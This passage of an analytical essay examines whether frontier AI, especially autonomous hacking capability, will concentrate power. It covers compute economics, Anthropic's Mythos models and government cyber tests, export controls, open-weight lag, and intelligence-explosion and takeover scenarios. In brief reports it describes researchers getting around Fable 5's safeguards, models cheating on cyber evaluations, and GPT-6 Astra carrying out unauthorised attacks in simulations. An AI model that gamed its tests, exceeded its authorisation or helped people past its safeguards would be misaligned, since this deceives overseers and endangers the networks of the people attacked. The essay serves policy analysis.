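| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2 to 22 TB/s | about 5 times |

The gap is likely to matter less for running a model than for training one. A chip generating text must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Training depends more on arithmetic and on fast, reliable links between thousands of chips. China could therefore run a large number of AI workers on its own chips while still depending on foreign ones to train better models. It would still need several Ascend chips to replace each Rubin,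 and the electricity to power them.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Export controls are one way in which computing power can stay in a few hands. Another is the cost structure of the industry. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, however many people use it, and each additional customer then costs fairly little. If training costs *F*, serving one customer costs *c*, and a company has *n* customers, its average cost per customer is

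$$\frac{F}{n} + c.$$

Suppose training a model costs $2 billion and serving each customer costs $100. A company with 20 million customers has an average cost of $200 per customer. If five equal companies share those customers, the average rises to $600. A company much larger than its rivals can charge less than their costs and still make a profit, so it may drive them out. Economists call a market like this a natural monopoly. The winner would then have the money for the next model and possibly sole access to the best AI.

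This has not happened so far. Several companies still compete at the frontier, and the lead changes every few weeks or months. Serving customers is expensive when a model works on each request for minutes or hours, which weakens the largest company's advantage. No company has enough chips to serve everybody. Models also go out of date quickly, so a company that falls behind with one model can compete again with the next.

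But investors have been paying for much of this competition in the hope of future profits. If a frontier model came to cost $100 billion, fewer would keep financing the companies in third or fourth place. Two or three surviving companies might still prevent a monopoly of force, but the risk is greater if the others survive only by renting chips from the leader.

### The case that small budgets will catch up

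Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that large budgets will eventually buy very little. They start from a measured relationship between training compute *C* and loss *L*, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7.$$

Each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the loss above 1.7, but no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. More compute can therefore do little to lower a loss that is already close to 1.7.

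They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The two start level, and after *t* years the gap in loss is

$$0.85\left[(1.4 \times 2.8)^{-0.155t} - (1.4 \times 2.8 \times 3.57)^{-0.155t}\right].$$

The formula gives these results:

| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Small developer's lag |
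|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The gap is widest after about three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's spending keeps growing. That growth would have to slow long before year 20, when the leader's budget would otherwise be about as large as the world's annual income. But the lag grows by almost half a year every year, so a small developer could be nearly ten years behind the leader and still have a model that predicts text almost as well.

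The paper predicts even faster convergence for running models, assuming that the cost of running a given model falls ninefold each year. Someone with a fixed budget could then soon afford to run one copy of the best model available, but a country with more chips could still run more copies.

Whether a small gap in loss makes rivals safe depends on the task. Gundlach and colleagues accept that loss may be a poor guide to who wins a contest. They also find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps. If one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent, they will seem almost equal on a short test, but on a task with 100 steps the first will succeed 37 per cent of the time and the second 13 per cent.

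Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the gap between models in a fixed low price range and the best models narrowed. But when they used parameter count as a rough guide to training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they call this evidence inconclusive.

The theory also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. But reasoning models also learn by reinforcement learning, which can take them beyond what people have written, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for these models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 came mostly from this kind of training, but it doesn't show whether the gains will keep growing with larger budgets. Open-weight models did not draw steadily closer to the frontier on ECI, but this is not a clean test of the theory because their developers were increasing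 their budgets too.

Reasoning models can also use more compute after training, by working longer on a problem or making several attempts. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which extends the theory to this case, finds that the gains are often predictable at first and then tail off. One relationship used for repeated attempts is

$$\log(\text{chance of success in } k \text{ attempts}) \approx a k^b.$$

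With illustrative values of *a* = −3 and *b* = −0.5, the chance of at least one success is 5 per cent with one attempt and 51 per cent with 20. Another twentyfold increase, to 400 attempts, raises it only to 86 per cent. Somebody must also be able to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a cyberattack, because it either works or fails, but much harder for a political strategy.

The paper also reports sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person, and has no fixed maximum. The leading models of 2026 fit the same pattern. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses extra compute for each answer, was barely ahead of Claude Fable 5 on ECI.

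These results concern how well a model does on a single task. A government with twenty times as many chips as a rival may gain little from using them all on one problem, but it can work on twenty times as many problems at once. For reading private messages, attacking thousands of networks or replacing officials, the number of tasks matters at least as much as how well the AI does each one. Developers with small budgets could therefore approach the model quality of those with large budgets while remaining far behind in how much work their models can do.

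## Claude Mythos: a hacking capability held back from the public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it considered the model dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Hacking is part of coercive power, and no company had publicly come closer to holding such a capability alone. OpenAI put a comparable model on general sale 16 days later. In June, however, Anthropic cut off every customer of the next Mythos model in one evening because of an order from the American government. In November, Anthropic was still choosing who could use the strongest version.

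### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the model's hacking skill to its general skill with software, since a model that can understand and change a complex program can also find its flaws. If so, any company that builds an equally good coding model will probably get a similar hacking ability, even if it doesn't aim for one.

In an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. Until the makers fix them, anyone who knows of them may be able to break in.

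Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start. It offered Mythos, with up to $100 million in free use, to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some of these partners were in a good position to check Anthropic's power, because Google builds competing models and Amazon and Microsoft control much of the world's AI compute. But they used Mythos as a service and did not receive its weights, so Anthropic could withdraw their access.

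On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the slow part of the work. The time these steps take is the defence time in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula, and a better model does not shorten it much if too few people are available to review and install the fixes.

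Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools. If that means 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them. Others benefited indirectly, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But a hospital or ministry that runs its own unusual software benefits little unless someone with access to Mythos examines that software.

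### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, so tests by others are better evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks that each check one hacking skill. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

A real attack requires using many skills in the right order. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers divided into four sections. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and has to do the rest alone.

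Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Small differences in reliability have a large effect on such results, as they do on any task with many steps. If a task had 32 equally hard steps and a model got only one try at each, a model that succeeded at 93 per cent of steps would finish about 10 per cent of the time, and one that succeeded at 96 per cent would finish about 27 per cent of the time. A model that finishes almost three times as often as another may therefore be only slightly better at each step.

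The simulation is also easier than many real targets. It has no security staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure it could be completed. A model that completes it can probably attack a small, poorly defended company once it has a way in. The result is much weaker evidence that the model could attack an army's networks or a central bank's. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could make some scores too high.

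### How long Anthropic was alone

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. By 30 April AISI had tested it and found it comparable to Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to finish the simulated attack.

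Anthropic therefore had a public lead of 16 days, or 23 if the lead ended only when outsiders learned that a rival had caught up. Both companies had their models for some time before announcing them, so the true lead could have been shorter or longer. Anthropic regained the lead in May with the newer Mythos Preview. By July, AISI knew of four closed models that had finished "The Last Ones", and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

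Anthropic may never have been the only developer whose models could do some of this work. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that found flaws just as well but needed more guidance from its user. Mythos Preview mostly added the ability to carry out a long attack unaided. That ability, rather than finding flaws with guidance, is what would let a small group attack many targets without hiring many hackers.

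Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examines the objection that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and no disaster followed. This is fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it does not show the hacking ability is harmless. OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped many users, and a careful attacker might take months to act or never be noticed.

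Sixteen days would be very little time to turn a hacking lead into lasting power over a country. But an attacker would not have announced its model on the first day, so its rivals would have had less reason to hurry. Anthropic used its list of flaws to get them repaired, but a company with other aims could have used a similar list to break into networks quietly.

### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released the next model in two versions on 9 June. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that passed questions about hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

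On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled them for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls in this way.

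Most of what is known about why the government ordered the suspension comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

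The government's account is consistent with this but less specific. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had worked to address the risks of the two models, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The article also reports that officials feared users could get around the safeguards.

Anthropic argued that the order was disproportionate. When it repeated the work in Amazon's report, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the one demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 over something they could do with Kimi. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with the report can check the claim more easily.

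The government's worry may still have been reasonable. A narrow way around the safeguards can be a sign that a broader one exists, and Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's abilities behind those safeguards. Anthropic said that nobody had found a broad bypass but that someone probably would eventually. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also caused harmless requests to be refused more often.

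On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Those 19 days were slightly longer than Anthropic's original lead over GPT-5.5.

The order concentrated power rather than diffusing it. Every customer lost the two models, but the order did not bar Anthropic's American staff from using them. Approved American organisations then got Mythos 5 back while foreign partners were still waiting. A foreign electricity company that had planned its defences around the model would have learned that another country's government could take it away without notice. An open-weight model does not carry this risk, even if it is less capable.

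### AISI's study of open-weight models

In July AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public measurement of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks suited people with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited experienced practitioners and eight suited experts with more than ten years' experience.

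GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is bad at long tasks.

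Across both kinds of test, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. CAISI (2026), a separate American evaluation, also rated GLM-5.2's hacking as similar to Opus 4.6's, but put the model's overall abilities six months behind. Hacking was therefore one of the areas where GLM-5.2 lagged least.

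The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated the cost of a simulated attack using 100 million tokens, and the average cost of those narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token attack | Cost per narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

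An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, but not if every attempt gets stuck at the same step. The comparison uses the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, and an attacker with its own chips would face different costs again.

AISI warned that the study did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest advance at the frontier. GLM-5.2 had matched models from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were much better than those. In February AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months would mean that the leading models could complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models could. But AISI found that Mythos Preview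 and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, so the gap at the time was probably larger.

If the lag of four to seven months had applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026. The older lag of six to ten months gives October 2026 to February 2027. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months.

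### Has an open-weight model caught up with Mythos?

Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. The results on "The Last Ones" now looked like this:

| Model | Access | Attempts finished | Average steps completed |
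|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | restricted | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | open weights | none | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | open weights | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable American models, July | closed | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Less than four months after Anthropic's announcement, anyone with enough hardware could therefore download and run K3, a model that had finished the attack at least once. K3 was still not as good as Mythos Preview. The average number of steps is better evidence of this than the number of successes, because each model made only ten attempts. If the two models were equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would get at least three of their four successes about 29 per cent of the time.

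The difference was clearer on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private company Irregular, reports that K3 could sustain long attacks much better than GLM-5.2 but had no confirmed success on the firm's most difficult set.

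The government testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so their results compare what the developers could do. Ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on, whereas K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. Someone without approval to use the restricted models might therefore get more hacking help from K3 than from a more capable American model.

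Kimi K3.1 Pro may have come much closer. Its reported ExploitBench score was 74.7, almost the same as the average of the top American models three months earlier. That would be a surprisingly large improvement on K3's 32 per cent, especially as Moonshot had removed hacking data from the new model's training. A different test set-up might explain part of the increase. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's own security results.

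As of 25 November, AISI's publications list included no test of K3.1 Pro and no study of open-weight hacking later than July. K3 had fallen short of Mythos Preview, so no government test had shown an open-weight model at that level.

Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking. This policy would still let it publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview once closed models had moved further ahead. The Chinese government may be stricter. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. If it applied such rules to published weights, countries without a frontier developer could wait longer for these abilities than AISI's figures suggest.

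### Who decides on access

The American government intervened at OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At its request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 in June only to partners the government had approved, and planned to widen access over the following weeks. In September OpenAI limited the cyber functions of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Later that month AISI reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A developer that restricts such a model therefore has to control what the model does on its own as well as what customers do with it.

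These restrictions marked a change in the government's role. Anthropic had worked with officials for several weeks before it expanded Glasswing on 2 June, and they apparently accepted that foreign organisations would get access. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* suggests that Mythos had already made the Trump administration rethink its stance on regulation. After the June order, Anthropic promised officials early access to any model that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as its own staff and computing power for government tests.

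One can read these events as a success for competition. A rival matched Mythos Preview within weeks, several closed models did so within months, and a Chinese open-weight model was not far behind. On this reading, no company could have kept this hacking ability to itself long enough to dominate anyone.

Alternatively, Anthropic and the US government together decided who could use Mythos. The first rivals to catch up were American, so the same government could restrict them all, and it restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. GPT-5.5 reduced Anthropic's power over its rivals but not the US government's power over other countries.

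The second reading can exaggerate how closely the company and the state acted together. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over the limits it wanted on military use of its models, and it publicly opposed the June order. Distrust between two institutions provides some protection against abuse by either, but only while they continue to disagree. Neither the company nor the state needed the public's consent to narrow the list of users.

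Competition lowered the price for approved users. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 and $40, less than a third as much. But the model has not become a commodity, because access is still limited to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* as it stood in mid-November.

Products that anyone can use now also contain the restricted ability. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and they scored 74.6 and 75.3 per cent, almost the same, on a test of scientific research. The ordinary Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two hacking tests. The public can therefore get close to frontier performance in most kinds of work while the developer keeps the hacking ability for itself and its chosen partners. The developer can gain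 this advantage over its customers by turning off the safeguards, without training a secret model.

### Results from unreleased models

Companies also have models that no customer can use. On 30 November Anthropic published four mathematical papers based on the work of unreleased versions of Claude. They concern lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Future quantum computers could break much of today's encryption. New encryption standards use lattice cryptography because mathematicians believe that even quantum computers could not solve these problems.

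The results do not threaten any system in use. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with more than 300 digits, even against their weakest versions. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. A panel of outside cryptographers that saw the work early found no new way for ordinary computers to break widely used lattice encryption.

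The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but nobody knows by how much. Human mathematicians had not yet checked the proofs independently. A computer program had confirmed that the proofs matched formal statements of the results, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. Anthropic said the findings lowered its long-term confidence in the two standards.

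Anthropic shared the findings with the outside cryptographers and the American government before publishing them. Rumours circulated for about two weeks, including false claims that the widely used RSA encryption had been broken. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, said in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* that there had been little reason to keep such a harmless result secret for so long. Anthropic could reply that outsiders needed time to confirm it was harmless.

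A practical attack would have posed a much harder problem. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method. If Anthropic had found a practical way to break both, publishing it early would have exposed that traffic to everyone. Keeping it secret to protect the public would have left only a few people able to read the traffic, giving one company and one government an advantage over all others.

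Public tests of released models would not have revealed that advantage. Rivals could have made the same discovery with their own unreleased models and also kept it secret, and each could have believed it was alone. The 16 days between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore measure one lead that both companies chose to reveal.

A developer that holds back a model can also lose its lead. In early December Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI took less than half that time to respond to Mythos Preview.

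## Automated AI research: how a lead of months could widen

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI systems. If they come to do most of it, the frontier could advance many times faster, and being four months behind would mean a much larger gap in capability than it does today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that small differences in technical skill between AI companies could then lead to large differences in power. This is the strongest argument that AI capabilities will spread too late, because it holds even if the follower stays only four months behind.

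### The same lag, a wider gap

If a follower stays a fixed time behind, the capability gap is the rate of progress multiplied by the lag. The best ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a lag of four months, the recent average for open-weight models, means a gap of about 5 points. If progress were ten times faster, the same lag would mean a gap of about 50 points, more than the 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released three and a half years apart.

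The gap takes time to widen. If the leader automates its research on 1 January and the follower does so on 1 May, the leader gains 12.5 points a month between those dates and the follower gains 1.25. The gap grows from 5 points on 1 January to 16 by 1 February and 50 by 1 May. After that, both advance at 12.5 points a month and the gap stays at 50. If the leader's progress then stops, the follower catches up four months later.

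The wider gap helps the leader most with work that speeds up as its AI improves, such as cyberattacks, and less with building drones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect research to accelerate most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive.

But rival governments would not speed up much either. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

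### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

A leader can lengthen the lag by keeping its methods secret or using more compute to run more AI researchers, while leaks shorten it. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the big AI companies think China has probably penetrated their systems already, although his account is second-hand.

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a secretive AI project could win even if progress was gradual. He started from Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of the others during or after the Industrial Revolution could have conquered them. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed should shrink in proportion, to between four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads of that length. The leading company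 could also use everyone else's published ideas while hiding its own.

Critics replied that a company that keeps all its technology to itself should fall behind, because companies that sell theirs earn money to develop more. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company could support such a company for a few years, and that a government could support it for longer by taxing everyone else. Companies have since compromised by selling the use of their models while hiding how they made them. This protects their methods only partly, because competitors can train their own models on the outputs, which is called distillation.

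Critics also pointed to leaks, noting that Britain had tried and failed to stop its industrial machinery from spreading abroad. Kokotajlo thought that one company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and that spies would have months instead of decades to steal them.

He later found a different mistake himself, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written in early 2021. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put it only about five weeks ahead.

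Kokotajlo imagines two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine-tenths of the acceleration instead comes from a wind blowing on both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the delay shrinks greatly. The wind stands for published research that everyone can use.

Kokotajlo's correction weakens the case for a monopoly less than it may seem to. If progress becomes ten times faster and the lag becomes ten times shorter, the capability gap stays the same. The shorter lag hurts a leader that needs a fixed amount of time to build weapons, but not one that needs only a fixed advantage in capability. Kokotajlo accepted that an advantage in ideas might be the better measure of who could take over the world. He still concluded that his original argument was wrong, so it no longer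 supports his 2019 estimate of a 30 per cent chance.

The outcome therefore depends largely on how much of the progress happens inside one company. Kokotajlo guessed that a company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it was doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of several years of rapid progress. Automation could raise a leader's share, because AI systems that do research don't publish papers or change employer unless the company lets them. Christiano had doubts about companies but agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war.

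### When software improves itself

Faster progress requires a strong enough feedback loop. Better software lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which then improve the software further. But the easiest improvements usually come first. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask which effect would be stronger. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of total effort more than doubles efficiency. This in turn more than doubles the research effort the software can provide, so the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration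 fades.

In a simple version, the number of AI researchers rises in step with software efficiency and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling then takes

$$2^{\frac{1}{r} - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the fifth takes anything from two weeks to two decades:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
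| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 21 years |
| 1 | the same | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | 2.5 months |
| 3.6 | 39 per cent shorter | 16 days |

The highest and lowest values of *r* in the table are the ends of the range used in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a Forethought model of what happens after AI fully automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching a limit. As software approaches the limit, *r* falls.

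They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. On their figures, the tenfold rate that produced a 50-point gap is possible but unlikely. At a threefold rate, a four-month lag would produce a 15-point gap.

These probabilities are partly guesswork. The estimate of the limit came from asking people how far software might improve and having others review the answers. One of the two agreed in a comment that the range should have been much wider, which would make very large explosions more likely. All the results also assume full automation has already happened, so they can't be used to predict when it will.

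### The shortage of chips for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. If a company had 100 times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher could run only a hundredth as many experiments. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, however quickly an AI designs it.

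Eth and Davidson take both problems seriously but think researchers could get round them. For example, a team could try ideas on smaller models or abandon weak ideas sooner. It could also improve an existing model instead of training a new one, as Moonshot did when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro in three months. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs.

Nobody has settled how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025 and got inconclusive results.

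Small experiments may also mislead, because some improvements work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. A company with 100 units of compute would then gain nothing from raising its efficiency from 100 to 1,000 until it bought more chips.

A shortage of chips would slow the leader, but it would slow followers with fewer chips even more. The shortage might still make a monopoly less likely, because making new chips requires companies in several countries. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. If AI also had to speed up the design and manufacture of chips, they expect power to spread across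 many countries and industries.

### A lead of months in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a race might go. In the scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors in late 2025. It concentrates on AI that can do AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help.

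Even that modest speed-up would matter if it lasted. Suppose it applied to all of OpenBrain's progress, and a rival six months behind had no speed-up. Over the next year, OpenBrain would do 18 months of work at the rival's pace, while the rival did 12. The rival would then need another year to reach OpenBrain's position, up from six months at the start.

By the middle of 2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. China has 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its government begins to merge the country's AI research into one effort. It could also steal OpenBrain's model, since OpenBrain has about 3,000 staff and can keep out only weak attackers. The theft would give China a better model and speed up its research by nearly 50 per cent, which would remove OpenBrain's advantage in speed.

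In the story, China does steal a later model in early 2027. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its best AI researcher, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. Its algorithms improve 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, and a shortage of compute for experiments prevents a larger gain. DeepCent is only two months behind, but at that rate OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in two months as human researchers alone would make in more than eight years.

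The story shows how spying could shorten the lag while the capability gap grew anyway. It is not evidence that this will happen, and its authors call much of it guesswork. Their forecast of the lag was about right for mid-2026, when real Chinese models were roughly four to seven months behind. Their forecast for automated research is harder to check, because companies report how much AI helps their staff more often than how much faster their models improve.

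### What happened to AI research in 2026

In September Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These findings are compatible. If Claude's 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, all the work would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 35 per cent. Doubling the speed would require removing half of the work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

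OpenAI claimed on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people choose what to work on. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had still needed human help.

OpenAI's researchers use such systems far more than they used to. Willison describes a chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steep rise after July started when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. But the chart measures only spending, and researchers could spend $600 a day on work that adds little.

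Ramez Naam made a similar criticism in his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, better models and much higher spending have not yet made AI much better at the work that matters most for the feedback loop. But flat results for part of a year do not rule out a later jump, such as when a model can finish a project without human help.

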